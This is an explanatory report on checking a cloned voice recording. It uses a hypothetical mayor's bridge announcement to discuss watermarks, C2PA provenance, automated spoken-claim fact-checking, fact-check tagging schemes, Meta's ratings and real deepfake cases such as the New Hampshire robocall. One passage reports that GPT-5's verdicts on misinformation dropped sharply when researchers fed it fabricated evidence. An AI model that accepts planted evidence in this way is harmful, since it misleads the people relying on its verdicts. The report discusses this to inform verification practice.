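Even a trusted signature may not name the mayor. According to C2PA's explainer, the signing key belongs to the software or hardware that did the work, and the core standard doesn't cover the identity of people or organisations. The press office would need to use an extension to the standard to add a verified statement of its identity. Without it, the record may show which program exported the announcement but not who was using it.

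A signature added by a recording device would not show whether a voice was synthetic. If somebody played a cloned voice to a phone that signs what its microphone picks up, the signature could correctly show that the phone had captured the sound and that nobody had edited it since.

### Lost records and how to recover them

A record of origin is easy to remove, and people often do so by accident when they convert or re-record a file. C2PA therefore allows a watermark to point to a copy of the record stored online. Software can also search for the record with a fingerprint, a short description calculated from the sound itself, much as a music app identifies a song. A fingerprint needs no hidden signal, but its matches are approximate.

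Approximate matching could help with the altered announcement. Most of the clip is still the mayor's genuine speech, so its fingerprint might lead to the record of the original even though the hash wouldn't match. Finding that record doesn't authenticate the copy, so a reporter would have to obtain the original and compare the two. The reporter could then hear that the mayor had named another bridge.

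### Who signs audio

C2PA began testing products for conformance in June 2025, and 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026. In August, Hanna (2026) said in *Introducing Credentio* that Google had nearly 40 conformant products, which had handled tens of billions of generated files, including audio. Google may therefore account for a large share of the approved products. Companies can use the standard without passing the tests, but other tools may not recognise their records.

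Makers of recording devices have concentrated on pictures. The Pixel 10 phone attaches a record of origin to every photograph from its camera app, according to Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*. The blog Jetstream (2026) reported in May that Google would extend this to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 within weeks. Neither report covers audio-only recordings. The mayor could film the announcement, so that the signed video included the voice, or the press office could sign an audio file afterwards. A signature added later shows that the office vouched for the file, but not that a microphone captured the sound.

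### What each result is worth

The table applies the possible results to the bridge clip.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark found | A particular company's tool generated or processed the audio | Who supplied the words, and whether the mayor approved them |
| No watermark found | Very little | The speech may be human, from an unmarked generator, or from one whose watermark has gone |
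| Record trusted | A recognised signer vouched for the file, which is unchanged since | Whether the signed statements are true, and often who made the recording |
| Record valid, signer not on the list | The file is unchanged since somebody signed it | Whether that signer deserves trust |
| Record invalid | The file or record may have changed after signing | Whether the change was innocent |
| No record found | Very little | Most of the questions a listener would ask |

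A watermark is good evidence of synthesis when its false alarm rate is low and nobody could have forged it. Missing ones are much less informative. Suppose that half of the clips a newsroom checks are synthetic, that 40% of the synthetic clips come from generators that add a watermark, and that the decoder still finds 80% of those. It will then find a watermark in 32% of the synthetic clips. For a clip without one, assuming no false alarms, the probability that it is synthetic is:

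$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.68}{0.5 \times 0.68 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 40\%$$

The search lowers the probability only from 50% to 40%. The drop should be even smaller for a deliberate forgery, because a forger can choose a generator that adds no watermark.

C2PA's two documents give slightly different advice about content with no record of origin. The deployment guidance recommends treating it cautiously. The explainer answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust it, and adds that they should assume nothing from the absence alone. The explainer's advice is better for audio because so many genuine recordings have never had a record of origin, though an anonymous clip about a bridge deserves caution either way.

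Neither method can settle whether the bridge is closed. According to the explainer, a file's recorded history by itself "cannot tell you whether the digital content is true, accurate or factual". A mayor who mixed up two bridges could sign a false announcement, and a properly watermarked clone could announce a real closure. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about images and recommend independent confirmation before any important decision. In *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which users often confused a file's origin with the truth of its content.

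### Legal duties to mark synthetic audio

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. This includes free and open-source systems. heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* gives August 2026 as the start, and the date in the original Act is 2 August. OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU in October, saying this was to comply with the Act. Systems already on the market may have until February 2027, under a European Commission proposal from November 2025.

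Article 50 also requires people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. This would cover a political consultant who cloned the mayor's voice for a campaign. It probably wouldn't cover a prankster at home, because the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use. The provider of the prankster's software would still have to mark the audio.

The Act doesn't prescribe one technique. A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies comply. Its first draft, published in December 2025, called for several layers of marking, including signed metadata and hidden watermarks. Using both fits the test results, since a watermark can survive when the metadata is lost, and metadata can hold far more information than a 16-bit watermark.

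California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in synthetic images, video and audio that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, as far as technically feasible. They must also offer the public a free tool for checking content. A 2025 amendment delayed the start from January to 2 August 2026, two days after OpenAI extended its checker to audio. The amendment also requires makers of recording devices, including voice recorders, to offer buyers in California a way to embed origin data in recordings, starting with devices produced for sale from 2028.

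Both laws place most of the duties on the companies that supply generators. A prankster can still clone the mayor's voice with an open model downloaded before those duties began, and no company can now add watermarking to that copy.

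## How spoken claims are checked for truth

Fact-checkers test a claim such as "the Alder Bridge is closed" by comparing it with evidence about the bridge. They do this by hand, and software now does much of the same work. Someone must first decide which claim to check, and a voice recording usually involves at least two.

### Four stages and one bridge

Chun and colleagues describe four stages that most automated systems share. The system first picks out statements worth checking (claim detection), then searches trusted sources for relevant material (evidence retrieval). It compares the claim with that material (verification) and returns a verdict of supported, contradicted or insufficient evidence, with a confidence score. Finally, it writes an explanation that points to the evidence behind the verdict.

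Suppose the voice in the bridge clip says: "Good morning. The Alder Bridge is closed. I know it's a nuisance." The greeting contains no claim and the nuisance is a matter of opinion, so the first stage should pick the middle sentence. It also has to add context that listeners take for granted, because the meaning of "is closed" depends on when somebody made the recording. The claim to check might become "Traffic could not cross the city's Alder Bridge at 8 a.m. on Tuesday."

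A search might then find a notice from the highways department, a traffic camera and some reports of a closure last winter. The third stage should discard the winter reports because they are about another date. If the camera shows cars crossing at 8 a.m., the evidence contradicts the claim, and the explanation can link to the picture.

The search may also find a dozen posts saying that the bridge is closed, all by people who heard the clip. Software that counted these as independent evidence would be checking the clip against itself. A forger could also publish fake notices. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that GPT-5 judged real-world misinformation correctly 96% of the time when nobody had tampered with the evidence. That fell to 64% when the researchers supplied fabricated evidence, and to 59% after a second round. Newer models may be harder to fool, but the result shows why the source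 of the evidence matters.

### What speech adds

Most systems turn speech into text before looking for claims, and Chun and colleagues argue that this loses a good deal of information. In conversation, a claim may be spread across several sentences. If a radio caller asks about the Alder Bridge and the host answers "Shut since six", software that processes one sentence at a time will find a question and a fragment but miss the claim that the bridge is shut.

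Tone affects how far listeners trust a speaker, and it can also reverse the meaning of the words. If the mayor mocks a rumour by saying "Oh, sure, the bridge is closed", the transcript looks like an announcement.

Transcription errors are common in ordinary recordings. According to Chun and colleagues, the speech recogniser Whisper gets about 2.5% to 2.7% of words wrong on clean audiobooks, while the error rate in one large podcast collection was about 18%. If errors were independent, the chance of transcribing all five words of "The Alder Bridge is closed" correctly would be about 87% at the lower rates and 37% at the higher one. Errors tend to cluster, so the second figure is probably too low. Which word is wrong matters more. If "Alder" is transcribed as "older", a search for the bridge may find nothing, and omitting a "not" would reverse a claim.

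Software also has to work out who is speaking, a step called diarisation, and it can swap two speakers who interrupt each other. Unlike a wrong word, which can change the claim, a swap changes who is credited with it. If a reporter says that the bridge is closed and the software credits the mayor, a fact-checker can still verify the closure, but the record will name the wrong speaker.

Claims repeated across episodes are also hard to check, because a podcast host can return to a claim months later without restating it in full. Finding the earlier version saves work, but the software must also detect whether the speaker endorses the claim. *WavePulse* (2024), which monitored American radio, classified broadcasts that discussed one narrative about the 2020 election. About 51% reported it neutrally, 36% debunked it and 10% promoted it.

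Chun and colleagues want systems to keep the sound available throughout. Evidence from a recording should come with the episode name and the start and end times, and an explanation should include a clip of three to ten seconds with the speaker's name, so that a reader could hear the mayor's sarcasm.

### Conversations as context

To show that context helps, Chun and colleagues use MAD2, a dataset of 1,000 two-person conversations in English, totalling about ten hours. They count 3,368 checkable claims in it, each labelled true or false. A text model given only the 15 seconds before a claim had an F1 score of 0.680, compared with 0.714 when given the whole conversation. Shuffling the other turns lowered these scores to 0.659 and 0.704, which they take as evidence that the order of the turns matters.

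*Context-Aware Multimodal Claim Verification in Spoken Dialogues* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, describes the dataset more fully. It reports only 1,230 checkable claims, although the number of sentences is still 8,192. The likely reason is a stricter definition, which admits only verifiable statements that matter to public debate and could do harm if false. The share of sentences worth checking drops from 41% to 15%, which shows how much it depends on what the first stage counts as a claim.

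In the later paper, the text model's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.008 to 0.043 across three ways of dividing the data, so the effect of shuffling could be chance. There is stronger evidence that context helps. Giving the text model the full conversation instead of the claim alone raised its AUC from 0.746 to 0.819, a significant gain in two of the three divisions. Adding the two sentences before a claim helped about as much as adding two on each side (0.779 and 0.780), which is encouraging for live checking. Adding the sound to the transcript did not reliably improve results.

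None of these models looks up evidence, however. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each conversation around a political claim that human fact-checkers had already rated, and every checkable sentence in the conversation was given the same rating. A sentence that correctly disputes a false claim could therefore be labelled "false". The models learn what sort of talk tends to go with each label, and no amount of such training would enable them to determine whether cars are crossing the Alder Bridge this morning.

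All the voices in MAD2 are synthetic, so a perfect deepfake detector would flag every conversation, yet 537 of the 1,230 claims are labelled true. This is consistent with the researchers' decision to leave cloned voices to other tools.

### Checking speech as it happens

When Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer debated on television in June 2024, the British charity Full Fact checked their claims almost in real time. According to Full Fact's *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* (2025), the team relied mostly on earlier work, because politicians repeat themselves. Its document of past verdicts had reached 22,785 words by polling day. Software transcribed the debate and flagged repeated claims, while people decided what was true and at least two editors reviewed the results. This method works well for claims that have been checked before, but less well for new ones.

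Such tools are spreading. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* reports that 12 of the 15 organisations that responded to a survey said they could now check speeches live, including seven that could not before.

*LiveFC* (Venktesh V and Setty, 2024) automated the whole process. The system transcribes a broadcast, labels the speakers, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, breaks it into questions and searches the web for answers. In the first US presidential debate of 2024, it found all 30 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had checked. Measured against PolitiFact's verdicts, its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, was 0.84. But the system gave verdicts on 691 claims in all, which makes finding those 30 less surprising. It also could only label each claim "supported" or "refuted", even when the evidence left the matter open.

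Much of what people say in podcasts can't be checked. *Annotation Tool and Dataset for Fact-Checking Podcasts* (Setty and Becker, 2025) reports that annotators labelled 1,960 utterances from seven episodes and found only 300 worth checking. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.57 for finding them, and a smaller model trained for the task scored 0.45. Both models are now old, but the task is also hard for people, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three annotators agreed.

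Newer systems are better suited to checking recent rumours. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, hired seven professional fact-checkers to judge 174 claims less than 24 hours old, then compared the professionals' verdicts with those of their own system, RealTiCheck. Users can set how much of the evidence must support a claim before the system accepts it. At a threshold of 75%, the professionals agreed with 88% of the system's "supported" verdicts. A threshold of 25% gave a better balance between wrongly accepting claims and wrongly rejecting them, with an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims.

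This setting could decide the verdict on the bridge clip. If one of four relevant pages confirms the closure, the system would accept the claim at a setting of 25% and reject it at 75%. RealTiCheck only separates claims that the evidence supports from all others, so rejection wouldn't mean the bridge was open.

Such checks have also become cheaper. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reached 76.4% accuracy on a standard set of written claims with a model small enough for modest hardware. In November 2026 the misinformation researcher Mike Caulfield left an AI agent to check 82 photographs overnight, and he judged the results to be far beyond what almost any person could do (*Manual fact-checking is over*, 2026). The agent checked pictures rather than speech, but much of the searching is the same once software has transcribed a spoken claim.

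At debates and press conferences, unlike in the bridge clip, everybody can see who is talking. Verum Signal's *Live press conferences, claim by claim* describes a service that checks only what listed officials say and ignores everyone else in the room. The service can treat the speaker's identity as settled by the event, but a fact-checker can't do that with a clip from a messaging group.

### Which claim to check

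At the first stage, a fact-checker with the bridge clip has to choose whether to check the content claim, "the Alder Bridge is closed", or the attribution claim, "the mayor said that the Alder Bridge is closed". Traffic camera footage can settle only the content claim, while the mayor's office can often settle both.

Datasets for automated fact-checking include both kinds. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) has a separate category for verifying quotes, alongside claims about numbers, events and causes. Setty and Becker also treat quotations as a type of claim, but found only ten among their 300 claims. Their example is "President Roosevelt said, 'Ich bin ein Berliner.'" John F. Kennedy said this, so the attribution is wrong regardless of whether the quoted sentence is true.

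Sometimes fact-checkers can check only the attribution claim, which is about who said or wrote something. Snopes' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the site checks only who wrote an opinion piece, because opinions can't be proved false. In March 2025, a voice like that of the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised Elon Musk in a supposedly leaked recording. PolitiFact rated the claim that the voice was Vance's as false without needing to decide whether Musk deserved the criticism. It cited an expert's analysis, the lack of any stated origin and a denial.

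Different parts of a single file may also need separate attribution checks. In January 2026 PolitiFact examined a supposed leak of Donald Trump talking about Jeffrey Epstein and Venezuela. It found that OpenAI's video generator Sora had produced the first part. The second part was a real exchange from the previous November, in which a reporter asked Trump why he sounded hoarse.

Software that prepares spoken claims for checking can assume who was speaking without anyone noticing. Venktesh V and Setty instruct a language model to replace pronouns with the names they refer to, so that each claim makes sense on its own. This is harmless in a televised debate. But if a voice that sounds like the mayor's is heard saying "I took the contractor's money", the rewritten claim would be "The mayor took the contractor's money", which assumes that the mayor was speaking when that may be in dispute.

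### Words that depend on the speaker

The two claims are easy to separate when the words report a fact anyone can check, but harder when the speaker's identity affects what the words assert or how far anyone should believe them. The table shows what a fact-checker could do with five versions of the mayor's clip, the last in the voice of the city's bridge engineer.

| Words in the clip | What would settle the matter | What follows if the voice is a clone |
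|---|---|---|
| Report: "The Alder Bridge is closed" | A camera or a visit | The bridge may still be closed |
| Confession: "I took the contractor's money" | Bank records, the contractor's accounts, witnesses | There is no confession, but other evidence may exist |
| Promise: "I'll reopen the bridge by Friday" | The mayor's confirmation now, and a visit on Friday | The mayor promised nothing |
| Order: "Close the bridge at noon" | A signed instruction or a call to the mayor's office | Nobody with authority gave the order |
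| Testimony: "I inspected the cables and they're cracked" | The inspection report or a new inspection | No engineer has vouched for the cracks |

**Confession.** A real confession is strong evidence, but a forger can fake one whether or not the mayor is guilty. Let $g$ be the probability that a guilty mayor would be recorded confessing, $i$ the same probability for an innocent mayor, and $f$ the probability that someone would forge a confession in either case. Ignoring the small chance that both happen, the likelihood ratio for guilt is:

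$$\text{LR} = \frac{g + f}{i + f}$$

Suppose $g$ is 1% and $i$ is 0.01%. If forgery is impossible, a recorded confession makes the odds of guilt 100 times higher. If $f$ is also 1%, it only about doubles them. Once an investigation shows that the clip is forged, $g$ and $i$ drop out and the ratio is 1, so the odds return to what they were before anyone heard the clip.

In September 2024, Facebook users shared a recording in which a speaker who sounds like Joe Biden admits to conspiring with Pakistan's army chief to remove Imran Khan as prime minister. The Pakistani site Soch Fact Check ran detectors, consulted experts and concluded that the audio was most likely AI-generated. That finding discredits the recorded confession, but only documents or witnesses could show whether there had been a conspiracy.

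Setty and Becker count predictions among the statements that nobody can check yet. A mayor's promise that a bridge will reopen on Friday is partly a prediction, but on Tuesday a reporter can check whether the mayor made it and whether the engineers think Friday is feasible. If the voice was cloned, the bridge might still reopen on Friday, but the mayor would not have promised it.

An order is neither true nor false, but a fact-checker can ask whether it was given and whether anyone carried it out. Just before the November 2024 state election in Maharashtra, India, the BJP released audio clips to support an accusation that opposition politicians had misused bitcoins to pay for their campaign. In one, according to India TV, the voice of Supriya Sule tells an associate to "cash all the bitcoins". Scroll's *BJP shared AI-generated audio clips targeting Opposition leaders in Maharashtra, says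 fact-checker* reports that the fact-checking organisation BOOM found the clips to be AI-generated. That finding answers whether Sule gave the order, but only financial records could show whether anyone moved the money.

The original bridge clip could itself be an order. If the law lets the mayor close a road by announcing it, the mayor could make "The Alder Bridge is closed" legally true by saying it, even while cars were still crossing. A prankster saying the same words would not close the bridge. A fact-checker therefore has to find out whether the words describe a closure or are meant to bring one about, because in the second case the content claim can't be settled without the attribution claim.

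Listeners have little reason to believe an insider's claim unless the speaker was in a position to know whether it was true. Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) reports that the first of the disputed Palanivel Thiagarajan recordings contained an accusation against his party colleagues involving $3.6 billion. That would be a serious lead if it came from a serving finance minister, but only an unsupported figure if it came from an unknown person with cloning software. Investigators would still need the accounts even if the recording were genuine, because a minister can repeat gossip.

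Research cited by Chun and colleagues found that misleading WhatsApp voice notes often follow a pattern in which the speaker greets the listener, claims to be an expert, insider or witness, and then makes the false claim in a worried or angry tone. "I work on the bridge" is a sort of attribution claim, but if the speaker is unnamed, a reporter has nobody to call to confirm it. It is better to ignore the speaker's credentials and check the claim about the bridge itself.

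### When the verdict is "unproven"

Calling a spoken claim true or false requires evidence that doesn't rest on the clip. When there isn't enough, the proper verdict is "unproven". *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of 4,568 real-world claims, also has a separate verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The distinction helps a reader decide what to check next. Suppose the claim is that a bridge is closed. If nobody has looked at the bridge, someone should go and look. If one camera shows traffic and another shows a barrier, someone should check when each picture was taken.

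In a case from August 2026, social media users in Pakistan shared a recording of a supposed argument between two senior members of the party PTI. In it, Senator Mashal Yousafzai's voice accuses the party's secretary general, Salman Akram Raja, of taking money in connection with bar council elections. Soch Fact Check asked both politicians whether the conversation took place, but neither replied. News reports included neither the original file nor any information about where the recording came from. At Northwestern University, 45 of 70 detection models rated the whole recording as probably fake, and analysts thought someone had joined two separate recordings.

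Soch Fact Check was right to call the audio "likely fake" and to add that the allegations in it "remain unverified". Rating the allegations false would have cleared Raja based on an audio test that had nothing to do with the bar council's elections.

When a search finds no support for a claim, a fact-checker can sometimes conclude more than "unproven", depending on whether a true claim would have left traces. In February 2026 a clip circulated in which a supposed victim of Jeffrey Epstein accuses Bill and Hillary Clinton of abuse. Tuquero and Briceño (2026), in *This isn’t ‘newly leaked’ audio from an Epstein victim about the Clintons*, found that the audio was AI-generated. They also searched for verified reports of victims making such allegations and found none. The press has covered victims' accounts in the Epstein case for years, so the lack of any such report is good evidence that no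 victim had publicly made the accusation, though it is weaker evidence about what happened in private.

The same reasoning applies to the mayor. Closing a busy bridge causes queues, diversions and complaints within minutes, so if a reporter finds none by nine o'clock, the claim is probably false. A cash bribe may leave no public trace for years, so a reporter who searches all morning and finds nothing can only call that claim unproven.

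## How fact-checkers, platforms and laws record the two findings

A reporter who has investigated the prankster's clip can publish two findings, that the Alder Bridge is closed and that the mayor's voice is a clone. Fact-checkers have a separate set of tags for each finding. Meta's programme uses a single list of ratings for both, and American law divides this kind of deception into at least half a dozen legal wrongs.

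### ClaimReview and MediaReview

ClaimReview is a set of tags that fact-checkers add to an article so that search engines and apps can identify the claim checked and the verdict. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research group, has led the project since 2015. By June 2022, 177 organisations had used ClaimReview to tag 136,744 articles, according to the lab's *MediaReview* (2022). For the prankster's clip, the tags would give the content claim, "The Alder Bridge is closed", and the verdict, "true".

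MediaReview is a set of tags for recording what somebody has done to a picture or recording. The Duke Reporters' Lab began work on it in 2019 with fact-checkers and technology companies, including Google and Facebook. That year somebody edited a video to make the American politician Nancy Pelosi look drunk, and it had 2.2 million views by the time one of Facebook's fact-checking partners rated it false, 32 hours later. A rating of "false" doesn't specify what is wrong with such a video. The lab's *What is MediaReview?* (2020) says the tags were meant to give fact-checkers a common vocabulary for manipulation and let them alert technology companies to it.

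The first version covered only images and video. In June 2020 the lab proposed six categories for audio, in *New Media Types*.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Original | Audio with no evidence of misleading alteration |
| Missing context | Unaltered audio with a wrong date or place, or a short extract that misleads |
| Edited | Audio that somebody has cut, rearranged or joined together |
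| Transformed | Audio with altered words or sounds, or synthetic speech such as a "sound-alike voice" |
| Staged | A recording made with actors or something similar |
| Satire or parody | Comedy or political humour presented as such |

The definition of "original" adds that the audio "may contain false or misleading claims". The mayor's lie about an open bridge would therefore be rated "original" in MediaReview and "false" in ClaimReview. The category was previously called "authentic", which people could easily have taken as a judgment on the claims in the recording.

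Even with both systems, none of the six categories records whether the person said or approved the words. A clone the mayor approved and a prankster's clone both count as "transformed", because the audio definition, unlike the one for images, doesn't mention an intention to mislead. A fact-checker can record this by adding a separate ClaimReview entry for the attribution claim, "The mayor announced that the Alder Bridge is closed", but has to think of doing so.

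The categories also depend on how somebody published or shared the file, which a fact-checker should consider under the definition of *OriginalMediaContent* on Schema.org, the website that maintains these tags. Last winter's closure announcement was "original" when the mayor's office posted it, but is "missing context" when a neighbour reposts it as today's news. Audio analysis would not reveal the difference. The lab has sometimes blurred the two questions, as when it described MediaReview as data on "which pieces of media are truthful".

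### What fact-checkers had tagged by 2022

By 1 February 2022, fact-checkers at 43 organisations in 22 countries had made 1,156 MediaReview entries. They chose "missing context" for 56% and "original" for 20%. The remaining 24% covered all editing, staging, satire and synthesis. The lab mostly found simple tricks with real footage, though it had expected deepfakes to be the main threat when it started. Fact-checkers told the lab that much of what they examined was unaltered video of people making false claims.

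These figures are weak evidence about audio today. The lab describes all the entries as images and videos, and the entries end almost a year before Microsoft researchers described cloning a voice from three seconds of speech. About 78% of the entries concerned posts on Facebook and Instagram, whose owner pays fact-checkers to examine them, so the tally probably missed most voice messages in private groups. Some fact-checkers were also still learning the categories. Still, the tally is a reason to ask where and when a recording was made before running a detector on it, since a detector would have had nothing to find in most of these cases.

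### Meta's single list of ratings

Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, last updated in May 2024, lets fact-checkers rate a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads as false, altered, partly false, missing context, satire or true. The "false" rating mostly covers claims, while "altered" covers media edited or synthesised in a way that could mislead people.

Meta lists fake quotes under "false", so that rating applies if a forger invents a quotation from the mayor and posts it as text. If the forger has a clone of the mayor's voice read the same words aloud, the rating should be "altered". But the rating should be "false" if the software isn't what misleads people, as when an obviously artificial newsreader announces a closure that never happened. A post that clearly discloses its use of AI can't be rated "altered" just for using AI, though a fact-checker can still rate any separate claim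 in it.

The table shows how the definitions seem to apply to the bridge clip.

| Version of the clip | MediaReview | Closest Meta rating |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor lied about an open bridge | Original | False |
| Somebody reposted last winter's announcement as today's | Missing context | False |
| A prankster used a clone; the bridge is closed | Transformed | Altered |
| A forger used a clone; the bridge is open | Transformed | Altered |
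| A clone read the mayor's approved text, with a clear AI label; the bridge is closed | Transformed | True |
| An impressionist did the voice; the bridge is open | Staged | False |

Meta gives the prankster and the forger the same rating, so a driver would have to read the fact-checker's article to learn whether the bridge was open. The two systems also use "missing context" differently. Meta reserves it for posts that imply something false without stating it, such as a misleading extract, and calls real media with a wrong date "false". Some of the 56% in the Duke tally would therefore be rated "false" on Facebook.

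Meta ended the programme behind these ratings in the United States in 2025. Social Media Today quotes its announcement that it would "no longer show new fact check labels" there. American users now see community notes instead, much like those on X. According to XYZ's *Meta's fact-checking U-turn*, Meta still works with fact-checkers in over 100 countries, including Poland.

Their number may soon fall. On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing community notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there. It gave no date for the change. The Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* reports that fact-checking will continue during the test and the public won't see the notes. Meta's Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that the company funds to review its moderation decisions, objected the next day. It argued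 that notes often rely on the work of fact-checkers, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* found that community notes could improve discussion if they were fast, widespread and hard to manipulate, but raised concerns about using them under repressive governments and during some elections and crises. Coverage is also a problem. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* found corrective notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X. A note's writer can mention where the audio came from, whether the claim is true, both or neither, so replacing ratings with notes makes it harder to count how often each problem occurs.

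### The recording from Iraqi Kurdistan

Meta also adds its own labels to media that may be fake, without waiting for a fact-checker's rating. It applied these labels unevenly around an election in Iraqi Kurdistan.

In October 2024, less than two weeks before an election, a media outlet affiliated with the Kurdistan Democratic Party (KDP) posted a two-minute recording. The outlet had about four million Facebook followers. Its caption said the speakers were Bafel and Qubad Talabani, brothers from the rival Patriotic Union of Kurdistan (PUK), discussing their "sinister plans" to rig the election. One man says the PUK is sure of at least 30 seats but must "get rid" of 11 that the KDP has been using to its advantage. The other agrees and says the result must look legitimate. The clip had an English voiceover and subtitles in English and Sorani Kurdish.

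The Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* describes how a user reported the post as misinformation and Meta closed the report automatically. A system that looks for posts likely to go viral also flagged it, but Meta decided it wasn't spreading fast enough for human review. Meta closed a second user's report too and, when that user appealed, upheld its decision based on a classifier score. The ruling doesn't give the score or explain what the classifier measured, so outsiders can't tell whether it had anything to do with the voices.

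The user took the case to the Oversight Board. A day later, Meta identified other posts with the same audio, including one on the KDP's own page. Three of them had over 1.5 million views in total, compared with about 200,000 for the reported post. Meta consulted a news organisation outside the region and one of the groups that advise it on harmful content. They pointed to a stilted conversation, disjointed background sound and the results of AI detectors. Meta then added the label "This content may have been digitally created or altered to seem real" to some of the posts, but not to the reported one.

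Meta said that labelling every copy might also put the label on posts that debunked the recording. The Board was not convinced, and on 19 June 2025 it ordered Meta to label the post. It warned that labelling only some copies could make the others look trustworthy. It also criticised Meta for not offering the label in Sorani Kurdish, although people could use Facebook in that language. Meta could automatically detect and label AI-generated still images, but for audio it relied on users to say they had used AI.

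The Board said that the case concerned whether the audio was authentic, "independent of the accuracy of the allegations made therein". But it reasoned that a label about the audio would also alert users to the accuracy of its content, so Meta's policy on manipulated media was enough. That is only partly right, because discrediting a recorded confession does not establish whether there was a plot. Someone would have had to investigate that separately, and the Board was concerned that Meta had no Kurdish-language fact-checkers available.

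In August 2025 Meta said it was implementing both of the Board's recommendations "in part". According to Meta's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025), it now also labels identical copies of a clip that has received this kind of label, unless the person sharing it is clearly condemning or debunking it. The labels exist in over 70 languages, but in its response Meta doesn't say whether Sorani Kurdish is one of them.

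### The New Hampshire robocall

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a call in a voice like Joe Biden's. It dismissed Republican efforts to attract Democrats as "a bunch of malarkey" and told people to "save your vote for the November election". It ended with "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday", although people could vote in both elections.

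Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with ElevenLabs. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer then told a calling company to display the mobile number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign for Biden. The company made 9,581 calls. By about eight o'clock that evening, the former chair had received 11 calls from strangers. Kramer admitted responsibility a month later, after the magician spoke to the press, and said he had wanted to warn people about AI.

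Regulators, prosecutors and voters brought separate cases over different parts of the deception.

| Alleged wrong | Law | Outcome for Kramer |
|---|---|---|
| False caller number | Federal Truth in Caller ID Act | $6 million fine |
| Artificial voice without the recipients' consent | Federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Lost a civil case |
| Misrepresenting where the call came from | New Hampshire election law | Lost the same civil case |
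| Not saying who sent and paid for the message | New Hampshire election law | Lost the same civil case |
| Trying to intimidate or coerce voters | Federal Voting Rights Act | Lost the same civil case |
| Impersonating a candidate | New Hampshire criminal law | Acquitted on 11 charges |
| Voter suppression | New Hampshire criminal law | Acquitted on 11 charges |

The largest penalty was for displaying a false phone number. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, checked 3,000 of the calls and fined Kramer $1,000 for each, then doubled the total because the misconduct was so serious. The law forbids displaying a misleading number with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the caller says and whether or not the voice is cloned.

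The FCC did use the message as evidence of his intent. It listed three false representations: that Biden had recorded the message, that people who voted in the primary couldn't vote in November, and that the calls came from the displayed number. The first is an attribution claim and the second a content claim. The third concerns the caller ID, which even a perfect deepfake detector wouldn't check. Lingo Telecom, which carried some of the calls, agreed to pay $1 million to settle a separate case.

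The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". The calls that cloned Biden's voice would therefore still have needed the recipients' consent, subject to some exemptions, if they had used a real recording of him. On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC confirmed that the restriction covers voices made with AI.

**The civil case.** Three voters and the League of Women Voters sued under this law, as well as the Voting Rights Act and two state election laws. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) recommended that Kramer pay each voter $7,500. All three had realised that Biden wasn't calling, and all three voted, but an attempt to coerce them was enough. The judge approved the recommendation that November in the court's *Order* (2025). Kramer never appeared in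 court, so the court accepted the factual allegations without a trial. It also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act.

New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). He admitted at the trial that he had arranged the message. Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that Kramer argued the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party hadn't sanctioned it, so the voter suppression law didn't apply. His lawyers also said that he hadn't impersonated a candidate, because the message didn't name Biden and Biden wasn't a declared candidate in the primary.

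The jury acquitted Kramer of all charges in June 2025. The verdict doesn't show which arguments persuaded the jury, or that the voice was real or the message accurate. The civil court said the acquittal didn't block the voters' case because they sued under different laws and had to prove less. Kramer told reporters that he would not pay the voters or the $6 million fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

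### What labels do to belief

An "AI-generated" label describes how content was made, but readers may take it as a warning that the content is false. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested this with news headlines in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. Across two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, the label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them. This happened with both true and false headlines, whether a person or software had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times as large an effect.

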